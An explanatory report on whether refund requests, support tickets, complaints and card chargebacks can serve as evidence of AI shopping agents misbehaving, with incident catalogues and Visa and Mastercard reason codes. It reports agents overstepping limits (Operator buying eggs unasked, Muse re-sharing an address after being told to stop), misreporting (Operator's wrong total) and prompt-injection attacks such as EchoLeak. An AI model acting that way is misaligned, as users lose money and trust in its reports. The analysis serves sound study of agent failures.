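# Consumer complaints and chargebacks as evidence of misbehavior by AI agents

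## What records are left when a customer objects to something an AI agent did?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions for a user, such as placing an order or cancelling a booking. OpenAI, Amazon and Meta all offer agents that can shop. An agent purchase is a payment that an agent starts for its user, with or without the user's final confirmation. Sometimes the agent orders the wrong thing or buys when the user only wanted to look. The customer can then ask for a refund, complain to a company or a public agency, or dispute the charge by formally objecting to it with the bank that issued the card. A dispute can lead to a chargeback, which reverses the payment and takes the money back from the merchant.

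All of these objections leave records, which companies and agencies began keeping long before AI agents could buy anything, mostly to settle who pays. But each record also marks a case in which a person rejected an outcome, so the records are of interest to anyone studying how agents misbehave outside the laboratory.

### A dozen eggs for $31.43

In early 2025 the columnist Geoffrey Fowler tested Operator, an agent that OpenAI had released as a preview to subscribers paying $200 a month. Operator had its own web browser and clicked through sites much as a person would. As Fowler recounted in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), he gave Operator his address and told it to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. He also logged in to his grocery delivery services so that it could search them, which gave it access to the credit cards saved there.

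Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price. Operator switched to Instacart instead, and he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase he had not asked for.

At least three companies now held a piece of what had happened. The bank had a charge with a merchant's name and an amount. Instacart had the itemized order: $13.19 for the eggs, a $3 tip, a $3 priority fee, $7.99 for delivery, $4 in service fees and 25 cents for a bag, which does add up to $31.43. OpenAI had whatever it kept of the agent log, the stored record of an agent's instructions, steps and outputs in one task. Operator's own report to Fowler put the total at $19.68, so even the agent's account of its purchase was wrong. (The log would also have had gaps by design, since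 Operator stopped recording whenever a user took over the browser to type a password.)

Only the conversation with Operator shows what the problem was. The bank saw a grocery order on a saved card, and Instacart saw a logged-in customer having eggs sent to his own address. Even the conversation is easy to misread, because Fowler had allowed Operator to add eggs to a cart on a different site. A person sorting thousands of such logs would have to notice that this permission did not include paying.

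OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, which required it to ask before any purchase. The company also said it was examining "why Operator occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests that Fowler was not the only customer affected, though OpenAI gave no count. The public knows about the purchase because Fowler wrote about it in his newspaper column. The column mentions neither a refund nor a dispute, so the purchase may not appear in any complaint records.

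One public catalogue, the AI Incident Database, recorded the egg purchase as *Incident 1028*. The entry briefly describes the purchase and lists the companies and systems allegedly involved and the people harmed. Catalogues like this are small. That database and a second repository together held 3,754 records in June 2026. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched both for *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* and found 695 incidents in which a deployed agent failed the people using or encountering it. A check of 280 records that their search had passed over found 23 more, which would put the total at around 900. Their definition of an agent is broad enough to include a 2023 chatbot conversation, so only some of these incidents are purchases. They also note that incident reports rarely describe approval requirements consistently, and those requirements are the most important detail in the egg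 purchase.

### How a card dispute runs

Suppose Fowler had disputed the charge. He is the cardholder, and his bank is the issuer. The merchant, Instacart, has its own bank, the acquirer. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard passes messages between the two banks and sets the rules.

A customer who disputes a card charge would start with the issuer, through its app or by phone. US law gives a credit card customer 60 days from the first statement that shows a billing error, and network rules commonly allow 120 days from the purchase or the expected delivery. The issuer asks a few questions and decides whether the objection fits a category that the network recognizes. If it does, the issuer files the dispute under a reason code, the network's label for that category. Many issuers credit the customer provisionally at this point. Some issuers absorb small losses because working the case can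 cost more than the disputed amount, and then the merchant never hears of the dispute.

Otherwise the network passes the dispute to the acquirer, which debits the merchant and usually adds a fee. The merchant can accept this or contest it through representment, which means sending evidence that the charge was valid. The networks have customarily allowed up to 30 or 45 days for this, but acquirers often give merchants less because they need some of that time themselves. Instacart could have shown a login to Fowler's account, a card he had saved himself and a delivery to his door. That evidence would have been accurate but would not have addressed what went wrong.

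The issuer then reviews the evidence. It can drop the dispute and take back the provisional credit, or continue to a further round called pre-arbitration. If the two banks still disagree, either can ask the network for a ruling that settles the matter between them. The loser pays fees that can reach hundreds of dollars, so hardly anyone would go that far over a grocery order. A dispute that the merchant ignores may end in about a month, while a fully contested one can last several months. US law separately gives the issuer two billing cycles, and at most 90 days, to resolve a customer's billing-error claim.

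No step in this sequence requires anyone to ask whether an agent placed the order. As a result, the bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorized, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). PYMNTS's *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026) reports that the e-commerce company Shopify announced on November 25, 2026 that it now gives its merchants additional evidence for chargebacks on agent orders. Because this evidence is meant to help merchants win, it will presumably be best at showing that an order was legitimate.

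### Four kinds of record

A card dispute is the most formal objection a customer can make, but probably not the most common, because most people would contact the shop first.

| Record | Who holds it | Typical fields | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund request | The merchant, or the agent's provider for its own charges | Order number, items, date, amount, a reason from a menu, the outcome | No |
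| Support ticket | The company that the customer wrote to | Account, time, the customer's own words, replies, attachments | No |
| Card dispute | Issuer, network, acquirer and merchant, each with a part of it | Card or token number, merchant, date, amount, reason code, evidence, outcome | No, apart from occasional totals |
| Complaint to a public body | The agency, and often the company it concerns | Date, company, product, type of problem, the customer's account, the company's response | Sometimes, with personal details removed |

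When an agent does the buying, the customer has to seek a refund from the shop, even if the shop delivered exactly what was ordered and the complaint is about the agent. A returns menu offers choices like "wrong item" or "changed my mind", and neither describes an agent that bought without asking. The agent's provider has its own refund process, but it often serves a different purpose. OpenAI's *Unauthorized ChatGPT or API Credit Purchase Charges* tells customers to supply the date, the amount and card information, but it covers OpenAI's own subscriptions and credits, not an agent's purchases from other shops, such as eggs from Instacart.

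A support ticket to the agent's provider looks like the most useful of the four. The customer describes in free text what the agent did, and the company reading it also holds the agent log. A ticket can also record failures that cost the customer nothing. The Washington Post reported that, in the same week as the eggs, Operator told Fowler it had found an internet plan for $13 a month. It had missed a minus sign, and the page was really offering $13 off his current plan. Fowler caught the error before any money moved, so no bank or shop could have a record of it, and a ticket was the only one he could have made. But the company that built the agent holds the best evidence about its behavior, and outsiders see none of it.

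The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency that handles complaints about banks and other financial companies, began publishing individual complaints online in 2012 and later added customers' own accounts where they agreed to it. The Federal Trade Commission takes reports about almost any business, but it shares individual reports with law enforcement and publishes totals. Both agencies designed their forms before AI agents could shop, so any mention of an agent will most likely be in the customer's account, and the agency will have no log of the agent's actions to compare it with.

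### How much agents buy in late 2026

The number of these records is limited by the number of purchases made through agents. These purchases currently work in two ways. In a confirmed checkout, the agent fills the cart and the user approves the payment. In a delegated purchase, the user sets conditions in advance, and the agent pays when it finds something that meets them.

OpenAI has moved towards confirmed checkout, though not steadily. It launched Instant Checkout in the fall of 2025, and that December OpenAI (2025) announced that customers could use it to pay for Instacart groceries without leaving ChatGPT. Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) recounts that the company soon moved away from the feature. Its replacement arrived on November 13, 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a wallet that "requires a security check for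 every purchase", open at first to US Pro subscribers. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (2026), the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a fingerprint or face scan, and each approval creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. The payments industry is working towards a similar signed record, called a mandate, of what a user authorized. If purchases normally left such a record, a case like the eggs would be easy to recognize because the approval would be missing.

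Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users to eventually hand purchases over entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Some delegated buying already happens. *Your AI can shop for you*, from the Utah broadcaster KSL, describes reporters' test of an Amazon tool that watches a product's price and buys when it drops far enough. Visa (2026) announced in July that agents in Europe were making live purchases at independent merchants, including the travel site lastminute.com, with more than 30 card issuers taking part. Visa says that the consumer explicitly authorizes these transactions and sets the parameters within which the agent acts, which could describe either confirmed checkout or delegated buying. The difference matters when reading complaints, because a customer who confirmed a checkout has to explain why they approved what they now object to, while a dispute over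 a delegated purchase is about what the instructions meant.

Orders placed by AI agents are growing very fast from almost nothing. Forter is a fraud-prevention company that sees orders across many merchants. Its report *Agentic BFCM* (2026) counted 197 times as many agent orders between November 26 and 30 as in the 2025 peak season, and lists Meta's Muse, ChatGPT and Grok as examples of agents that complete them. The average agent order was $218. Only 20% of those orders went through a commerce protocol, a standard way for agents and shops to exchange order details. The rest presumably went through the checkout pages people use, where an agent's order can look like a person's.

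Agent purchases are a tiny share of all shopping. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, about 0.05% of the $40 billion in total payments it recorded over the same period a year earlier. Some companies also refuse agents. Constantin reports that Amazon stops outside agents from buying on its platform and that United Airlines will block them from booking tickets. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them.

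### Objections as labels

Agents make many purchases even if they account for only a tiny share of shopping. At Forter's average order value, Stripe's $20 million would be roughly 90,000 purchases over one long weekend. If one buyer in a hundred objected (a made-up rate for illustration), there would be about 900 objections, more than the 695 incidents Wang and colleagues gathered from two public repositories covering several years.

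Customers' objections might serve as labels for AI agents' bad actions. In machine learning, a label is the category attached to a record. Good labels take a lot of work, because somebody has to write the tasks, run the agent and judge what it did. Customers who object have already done some of the judging by marking the result of a real task as unwanted, with their own money at stake. Millions of people already do this every year for ordinary purchases. As agents take over more of the buying, these objections might provide more labels than any test laboratory produces.

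A charge can be evidence that an agent misbehaved without showing whether its action was misaligned. Agent misbehavior here means any action that goes against the user's instructions or evident wishes, whatever the cause. Operator's purchase of eggs, when the user had asked it to find cheap ones, clearly qualifies. A misaligned action is misbehavior that results from what the agent was pursuing, rather than from a slip, missing information or an attack. The purchase would be misaligned if Operator treated buying the eggs as part of the request and went ahead when it should have asked, but not if it tried to ask and the confirmation step failed. OpenAI called the purchase a mistake and published no cause, and the charge would have been $31.43 in either case.

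## Which complaints describe misbehavior by the agent, and how many have been collected?

A customer who finds an unwanted charge seldom knows what caused it. They can fairly complain "I didn't want this" whether the agent ignored a spending limit, the shop shipped the wrong item or they changed their mind a week later. At least eight causes can produce the same complaint, so anyone using complaints as labels has to work out what caused each one.

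| What happened | Example | Agent misbehavior? | Misaligned action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent exceeded its instructions | The customer sets a $200 cap and the agent places a $230 order | Yes | Depends on why |
| The agent misread its instructions | Asked for affordable running shoes, the agent buys a pair for $180 | Yes, if the customer's meaning was evident | No |
| The agent filled a gap badly | The agent books a flight with a connection that nobody could make | Yes, if almost any customer would have objected | Depends on why |
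| A web page manipulated the agent | Hidden text on a shop's page tells the agent to add a warranty | Yes | No, this is an attack |
| The agent reported falsely what it had done | The agent tells the customer it cancelled a subscription, and the renewal goes through | Yes | Depends on why |
| The merchant failed | The agent orders size 9 and the shop sends size 7 | No | No |
| A thief used the card | A thief's own agent buys a laptop with a stolen card number | No | No |
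| The customer changed their mind | The shoes are exactly as ordered, but the customer no longer likes them | No | No |

The $200 cap and the running shoes are examples from *Agentic Commerce Chargebacks* (2026), a guide for merchants by Chargeflow, a company that fights chargebacks for them. The $230 order looks like the easiest case in the table, but the customer may have raised the limit later in the conversation, and Chargeflow advises merchants to check for that first. If not, the agent misbehaved. It may have left shipping out when it compared the price with the cap, which would be a slip. The action would be misaligned only if the agent worked out the full $230 and bought anyway because it was pursuing a completed order more than an order within the limit.

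A false report can also be either a mistake or misbehavior. An agent may click "cancel", miss a confirmation page and mistakenly report success, or it may report success without having tried to cancel. The customer sees the same renewal charge in both cases.

### Hard cases

*Authorizing Agentic Payments*, by the law firm Goodwin, describes a purchase that is much harder to classify. An agent books a connecting flight that meets every condition the user stated but leaves the passenger only one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. Goodwin points out that the user could dispute the charge as unauthorized by arguing that a usable ticket was an implicit condition of the request.

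The booking agent misbehaved because it went against the user's evident wish to catch the flight, even though it broke no instruction. The ticket does not show enough to tell whether the agent was also misaligned. It may not have known that passengers recheck bags at that airport, in which case it lacked information. Or it may have noted that the connection was probably too short and booked the flight anyway because it satisfied the user's list, in which case it pursued the stated conditions at the expense of the trip.

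A longer connection is harder to judge. With two hours, many passengers would make it, some would rather not risk it, and reviewers would disagree about what the user evidently wanted. A workable test is whether almost any customer would have refused the purchase if the agent had shown them the detail beforehand. Almost all would clearly have refused the one-hour connection. A final-sale ticket, another of Goodwin's examples, is less clear, since many people accept such terms for a lower price and object only when their plans change.

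Parts of a recent case involving Muse, Meta's personal agent, are clear and others are not. TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* covered a complaint by Matt Robb, a YouTuber who reviews tech, that Muse had given out his home address without permission. According to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home*, Robb was selling a used keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. He let Muse handle conversations with buyers and gave it his address as the pickup location. Muse accepted a lower price, sent a buyer the address and, when the man messaged from outside the building, replied "Yep I'm here!" Robb was out and didn't know about the visit.

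Sending the address could be a reasonable interpretation of "pickup location". But according to Robb, he then explicitly told Muse to stop sharing it, and Muse sent it again when he had friends test the instruction. The second disclosure is much easier to label as misbehavior because Robb had by then stated his wishes. A complaint that describes the same behavior before and after a correction is better evidence than one that describes a single event. Robb's account doesn't establish, however, whether Muse was pursuing a quick sale or had lost track of the instruction.

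No bank would have a record of this, because Robb was the seller and the buyer lost an afternoon but had no charge to dispute. Users' complaints are also a poor guide to harm that falls entirely on other people. In their study of agent incidents, Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed another member from a gym's waitlist while testing what the booking system would let it do. When asked to undo this, the agent reported that it could not restore the member's place. If its user had wanted a place regardless of the effect on others, the agent would have done what the user wanted, and it would not have misbehaved as the term is defined here.

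### Regret, and the disputes that would happen anyway

Some customers will blame an agent for purchases they made themselves. Walk-Morris (2026), in *Shoppers burned by bad AI recommendations*, reports on a survey in which some shoppers regretted following AI advice about what to buy. The advice may have been bad, but the AI system only gave advice, and the shoppers made the purchases. Other customers will forget purchases they authorized. Chargeflow expects customers to set up an agent, forget about it and be surprised by their statement months later, even though the agent did exactly what they asked.

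Customers also have reasons to present regret as a different complaint. Regulation Z, the US federal rule that covers credit cards, lets consumers dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, and Goodwin warns of "buyer's remorse dressed up as a Regulation Z dispute". A customer who merely dislikes what the agent chose gains nothing by admitting it. Using an agent makes a false complaint more plausible, because the customer can say that the agent went beyond their instructions and the shop has no way of knowing whether it did.

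Disputes of this sort were common long before agents could buy anything. In first-party misuse, often called friendly fraud, a cardholder mistakenly or deliberately disputes a charge they made or accepted. In discussing this problem, PayPal's *The evolution of dispute management* cites a Mastercard figure that fraudulent chargebacks make up around 45% of merchants' chargeback volume worldwide. Mastercard also links a quarter of the chargebacks on its network to recurring payments, where customers were trying to cancel a subscription or did not recognize a purchase.

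Customers will dispute agent purchases for these ordinary reasons too. Suppose they dispute 50 of every 10,000 agent purchases for reasons unrelated to the agent, and another 10 because the agent misbehaved. (Both numbers are made up.) A researcher who counted every dispute as agent misbehavior would be wrong five times out of six. The error rate would be even higher for a very reliable agent, because disputes about misbehavior would become rarer while the ordinary ones continued.

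### Tracing an incident to its causes

Identifying who or what failed does not explain why an agent acted as it did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields, where investigators treat an accident as the result of a chain of causes. The paper divides the causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

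System factors are problems that are present in every task an agent does. They can lie in the training data and human feedback, the learning method, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), or the scaffolding, which is the software that connects the AI model to its user and tools. Contextual factors are specific to one task: an unclear request, a tool that is unavailable or has too much access, or information that is missing, misleading or planted by an attacker. Cognitive errors come last in the chain, closest to the harm. They are failures to observe something, understand what it means for the task, choose well between possible actions, or carry out the chosen action. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" for observable flaws in behavior and do not assume that agents think as people do.

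Goodwin's flight could involve any of these. The developer may have rewarded the agent for completed bookings during training, which would be a system factor. The airport's page on connection times may have been down, which would be a contextual factor. The agent could also have made a cognitive error. It could have overlooked the note about rechecking bags, read the note without relating it to a one-hour connection, recognized the problem and booked anyway, or picked a better flight and then clicked on the wrong one.

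Several of these factors can apply at once, and Ezell and colleagues intend them to be combined. Their example is an agent that sends private data to a stranger because of a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants where the agent will read it as an instruction. The planted text is a contextual factor and the lack of a filter is a system factor, and different people can fix each. A collection that allowed only one cause per complaint would leave out one of the two.

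This scheme has no separate category for misaligned action. Misaligned action would usually count as a decision-making error caused by a system factor, such as the learning method. The closest example in the paper is an agent that tries to manipulate a user into buying a product instead of looking for one that meets the user's needs.

The paper applies the scheme to one real case, which suggests that outsiders can find out only part of what happened. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could identify the missing filter and the malicious email. They could not establish whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden command for a request by its user, which would be a slip, or had recognized it and complied, which would be a misaligned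 action. Researchers had analyzed this vulnerability and Microsoft had publicly fixed it, but a disputed grocery order comes with far less detail unless someone obtains the agent log.

### Twelve ways an interaction fails

Wang and colleagues asked what went wrong between the agent and the people around it, leaving causes aside. They searched the incident catalogues for the names of 98 agent products, the tag "agentic", and "agent" or "bot" in the title. Removing duplicates left 950 candidates, and they checked each against the news reports behind it. They dropped 135 because the system was not an agent, 52 because nothing had failed, and 68 because the harm arose outside the interaction.

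Two of the researchers then described what went wrong in 200 randomly chosen incidents and grouped the descriptions, revising the groups more than sixteen times before the definitions settled. To check the categories, both separately coded 139 incidents. Their agreement on the failure modes ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so other people could probably apply the categories with similar results.

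| Stage | Failure mode | What happens | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the interaction | Unclear agent role | People do not know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 88 |
| | Unclear provenance | People cannot tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 224 |
| | Limited visibility | The user cannot see what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 38 |
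| | Insufficient control | The user cannot easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 |
| | Boundary violation | The agent does more, or reaches further, than the user understood they had delegated | 261 |
| When something is wrong | Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people | 152 |
| | No timely intervention | The problem is visible, but too late to stop it | 60 |
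| | Intervention or handoff failure | The user tries to stop the agent or reach a human, without success | 42 |
| | No effective repair | People cannot undo the action or get a remedy | 42 |
| Over time | Behavioral drift | The agent moves away from its role or the user's current wishes | 56 |
| | Overextended authority | Permission given for one purpose spreads to others | 44 |
| | Unhealthy dependency | People come to rely on the agent for support, judgment or skills | 54 |

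The counts add up to 1,142 because one incident can involve several modes. Boundary violation is the largest category and best fits complaints about purchases. Wang and colleagues use Operator's egg purchase as an example of an agent turning a request for information into an action. But the category also includes an image tool that lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot. A person took part in each step in 170 of the 261 cases, so most of them are unlike an agent shopping on its own.

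The modes also mix accidents with attacks. In one incident, an attacker reached the control panel of a trading agent and used deceptive prompts to make it transfer about $106,200 in cryptocurrency. Wang and colleagues discuss it under limited visibility, next to an agent that deleted 15 years of family photographs while tidying a desktop. The grouping makes sense for designing a better interface, because neither user could see what their agent was about to do. But the two incidents have almost nothing in common for someone looking for misaligned actions. The researchers relied on observable evidence and did not try to infer what an agent was pursuing, which was sensible because they worked mostly from news reports.

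Complaints could be sorted into the same categories, often from the customer's account alone. For example, "I told it to stop and it kept going" describes an intervention failure, whatever the reason. The categories would not provide the label that alignment researchers want most.

### The Agent Incident Registry

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogued agent failures, separating attacks from accidents. They aimed to connect public reports of these failures with the tests that researchers use to evaluate agents. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. Merging reports of the same event left 487 records, disclosed between 2022 and September 2026. Each record has a source and a word-for-word quotation that supports it.

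The registry also classifies each record by who acted. The agent acted in 380 records, someone targeted the AI system in 69, and a person acted on its output in 36, as the shoppers who regretted following AI advice did. The other two records involved only an elicited response. Kumar and colleagues concentrate on 336 records in which the agent that acted was a generative system, meaning one built on a language model or similar technology. Of these, 81 involved realized harm, meaning that a real party suffered a consequence. A security researcher's demonstration that an attack would work does not count, so the registry lists no realized harm for EchoLeak, but it does for a coding agent that deleted a company's live database in July 2025.

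| How the event became public | All records | With realized harm | Generative agent acted | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 | 56 | 44 |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 | 38 | 34 |
| Vulnerability reported responsibly | 199 | 2 | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 487 | 184 | 336 | 81 |

The row for safety failures, which involve no attacker, matters most for consumer complaints because it covers agents that buy the wrong thing unprompted. Of the 92 safety failures, 44 involve systems that are not generative, mostly physical machines, and in another 10 the agent did not itself act. In the remaining 38 cases, a generative agent went wrong without an attacker, and 34 of these involved harm. Not all 38 are misaligned actions, since an agent can delete the wrong folder by accident.

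It is unclear how many of the 38 concern purchases. The registry sorts records by type of system, such as coding agent, browser agent or consumer chatbot, and has no heading for shopping. Kumar and colleagues also left financial losses out of their analysis because too few sources reported them.

Some popular tests, however, include only cases with an attacker. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark that combines 17 tools an agent might use with 62 attacks to make 1,054 test cases. Each case tests whether the agent follows an attacker's instruction in text returned by a tool, so an agent could pass every case and still buy eggs when a user asked it only to look for them. The cases also cover only three of the registry's twelve types of system.

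This comparison is weak evidence about agent testing in general. InjecAgent tests prompt injection, as its designers intended, and Kumar and colleagues offer it as one worked example. They note that another well-known benchmark, AgentHarm, tests whether agents refuse harmful requests, which also differs from testing whether agents go wrong on harmless ones. To cover failures without an attacker, they suggest varying the task, the permissions and the state of the system the agent works in. Customer complaints could supply realistic tasks to start from.

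### Why the registry gives no failure rate

Kumar and colleagues reject 24% (81 of 336) as the rate at which agents cause harm, because the 336 records are a selection of published events and nobody knows how many tasks agents carried out in total. Tasks where an agent worked as intended are not recorded.

The 24% is not very reliable even for published events, because it depends on which sources are included. Kumar and colleagues removed all 75 records from one independent research website, a prolific publisher of vulnerabilities. None of those records involved realized harm, so the total fell from 336 to 261, the number with harm stayed at 81, and the share rose to 31%. Removing the ten largest sources raised it to 40%.

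Comparisons between kinds of agent are also unreliable. Harm appears in 8% of the records about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous systems, but the difference may reflect what people choose to publish about each kind rather than how dangerous autonomy is. Most of the assistant records are vulnerability reports and demonstrations, which almost never involve harm, while most of the fully autonomous ones are real attacks and accidents.

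The registry has other weaknesses, which its creators mostly disclose. One person made or settled the first labels, and a second checked them all but could see the first person's labels, so there is no measure of independent agreement. The researchers work for a company that sells security products for agents and therefore benefits if agents look dangerous. They acknowledge that this conflict of interest bears on what they collected and how they coded it. They refuse to publish failure rates or rank vendors, and they have released the records and coding rules for others to check, which is some reassurance.

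Its counts also differ from counts of complaints because each event gets one record, however many people it affects. If a faulty update made a shopping agent double the orders of 10,000 customers, the registry would gain one entry, while banks might receive thousands of disputes. Adding the registry's 487 records to the 695 incidents of Wang and colleagues would count some events twice, because both draw on incident databases.

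### No published count of disputes

No card network, payment processor, bank or public agency appears to have published a count of disputes over agent purchases. Chargeflow, which sells help with chargebacks, states in a guide updated on November 17, 2026 that "no public dispute data exists yet for agent orders". Its statement carries some weight because the company would benefit from quoting a large number if there were one.

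Several published figures on chargebacks and AI shopping do not count complaints about misbehavior by agents. Chargeflow gives a projection of 286 million chargebacks worldwide in 2026, which covers purchases of every kind. Visa (2025) announced in December 2025 that it and its partners had completed "hundreds" of agent-initiated transactions, but did not say whether anyone had disputed one. *Agentic Commerce, June 2026* (2026), from Evidora, another vendor, cites a 1,247% rise in orders referred by AI agents through October 2025. That figure measures orders rather than disputes, and people may have completed many of those orders themselves after an AI system suggested the shop.

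The count is missing partly because the networks have no separate category for disputes about agents, as Chargeflow notes. Merchants also have trouble telling which orders came from agents. Arkose Labs, a security company whose figures Chargeflow reports, found that only 2.3% of legitimate AI agent sessions between July and September 2026 carried a verified digital signature. ChatGPT's agent was an exception, signing 78.4% of its sessions. A count limited to signed orders would therefore consist largely of complaints from ChatGPT's customers and make its agent look like the main source of trouble.

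Financial liability may produce better records of agent misbehavior than research has. At a banking conference in November, according to PYMNTS, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. Applying that rule would require deciding, case by case, whether the agent had done so. American Express has already made a promise that calls for similar decisions. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* reports that the company has committed to covering erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network. To pay those claims, American Express will need to distinguish an agent's error from a customer's regret, and its claim files could become the first large set of purchases sorted that way.

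## How do card networks code disputes over purchases made by agents?

Issuers file every card dispute under a reason code, which determines the deadlines and the evidence each side must produce. Visa and Mastercard wrote their codes for fraud, problems with merchants and payment system errors, so when an AI agent buys the wrong thing, the issuer has to use a code meant for something else.

### Visa's conditions and Mastercard's codes

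Visa calls its reason codes dispute conditions and numbers them in four families. Mastercard covers roughly the same ground with fewer, broader codes.

| Visa family | What the dispute alleges | Visa conditions most relevant to agents | Nearest Mastercard code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, fraud | The cardholder did not make or allow the purchase | 10.4, fraud in a purchase made without presenting the card | 4837, no cardholder authorization |
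| 11, authorization | The merchant took payment without the issuer's electronic approval | Probably none | 4808, authorization-related |
| 12, processing errors | The merchant charged the wrong amount, charged twice or sent faulty data | 12.5, incorrect amount; 12.6, duplicate processing | 4834, point-of-interaction error |
| 13, consumer disputes | Something went wrong with the goods, the delivery, a cancellation or a refund | 13.1, not received; 13.2, cancelled recurring transaction; 13.3, not as described or defective; 13.5, misrepresentation; 13.7, cancelled merchandise or services | 4853, cardholder dispute |

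This scheme is older than shopping agents. Visa (2018) listed conditions 12.5 and 12.6 in a guide for merchants, and Visa (2024) kept the numbering in a later edition.

The word "authorization" can mislead anyone searching this data for agents that acted without permission. In family 11, it means the electronic approval that a merchant gets from the issuer before taking a payment. An agent that spends without its user's permission normally passes that check, because the card is valid and the account has enough money. Complaints about such an agent would more likely be in family 10, with complaints about stolen cards.

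Other payment companies divide complaints differently. In *Dispute reason codes*, the payment processor Adyen's list for merchants, the US debit networks Accel and STAR use one code, 4000, for goods that were returned, never received, damaged or not as described. Affirm, which lends money for purchases, has ten plain categories, including "unrecognized charge" and "other". A researcher pooling disputes from several companies would have to merge them into the broadest categories that any of the companies uses, unless the codes came with the customers' own descriptions of what happened.

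### Why issuers choose the codes they do

The bank picks the code after the cardholder explains what happened, and it has good reason to pick one whose requirements it can meet. For a dispute under 13.3, the bank generally has to explain how the goods differed from their description, and the cardholder has to have returned them or tried to. A dispute under 10.4 rests mainly on the cardholder's statement that they took no part in the purchase. If an agent orders groceries that nobody wanted and the family eats them anyway, 13.3 is practically unusable, but 10.4 may still be available. However, banks commonly cancel a card after a fraud report, so a cardholder who wants to keep the card might describe the same order as a problem with the goods.

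Deadlines also affect the choice. Chargeflow's *Stop BFCM chargebacks before they ship* explains that the filing limit and its starting date depend on the condition, and that a 540-day limit covers only some delayed deliveries, such as pre-orders and travel. Visa's *Updates and clarifications to dispute rule language* describes cases involving travel agencies in which the issuer must wait 30 days after the merchant cancels a service before disputing the charge.

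Suppose an agent books a hotel for the wrong week, and the customer notices seven months later while packing. The deadline for a dispute under 10.4 has probably passed, but the customer might still be able to dispute the charge under 13.1, for services not received. That code fits badly because the hotel was ready to provide the room in the week the agent booked. If the issuer uses it anyway, the agent's error is recorded as the hotel's failure to provide a room.

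PYMNTS reports that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds to dispute an agent's purchase, so identical complaints could be coded differently depending on the card. Banks may not have settled their own practice either. The law firm FBT Gibbons advises them to find out how they currently classify disputes in which the customer gave an agent the card details but objects to what it bought, and to do so before they receive many such disputes.

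Rule changes can also shift the counts even if agents behave the same way. According to the payment company RapidCents, Visa revised part of the evidence standard for 10.4 disputes, effective October 24, 2026. The revision concerns Compelling Evidence 3.0, a procedure that lets merchants answer a fraud claim by showing that they already had a relationship with the customer. Issuers have less reason to use a code when merchants can easily win disputes filed under it, so a rise or fall in 10.4 disputes after that date might only reflect the new standard.

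### Six agent failures and their probable codes

Neither Visa nor Mastercard appears to have published advice on how to code disputes over agents' mistakes. The table below is therefore an interpretation of the codes' wording, and an issuer could reasonably choose different codes. The table assumes the merchant delivered exactly what the agent ordered.

| Agent failure | Probable Visa condition | Probable Mastercard code | Why the code fits badly |
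|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong item | 13.3, or 13.7 if the customer returns it and gets no refund | 4853 | The shop described the item accurately |
| Duplicate order | 12.6, or 10.4 for the second order | 4834 or 4837 | The agent placed two real orders, and the shop charged once for each |
| Over budget | 12.5 or 10.4 | 4834 or 4837 | The shop charged the price it displayed |
| Purchase never requested | 10.4 | 4837 | There was no thief, and the customer had given the agent access to the card |
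| Unwanted subscription | 13.2 if charges continue after a cancellation, otherwise 13.5 or 10.4 | 4853 or 4837 | The shop may have shown the agent its renewal terms |
| Manipulated agent | 10.4, or 13.5 if the shop planted the misleading text | 4837 or 4853 | Neither code records that someone attacked the agent |

A single purchase can fit several codes. FBT Gibbons gives the example of a customer who asks an agent for a replacement filter and gets the wrong one at double the price. If the customer tells the bank "I never agreed to buy this", the issuer will probably choose 10.4. "They charged me twice what I agreed to pay" suggests 12.5, and "it doesn't fit" suggests 13.3. All three complaints are true and describe the same action by the agent. The code might depend on which one the customer mentions first, or on the order of the choices in the bank's app.

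Condition 10.4 appears in five of the six rows, and it covered quite different events even before agents made purchases. Visa's *Other Fraud*, a page of advice for merchants, lists two common causes on the cardholder's side: a thief obtained the account number, or the cardholder did not recognize an unclear merchant name and assumed fraud.

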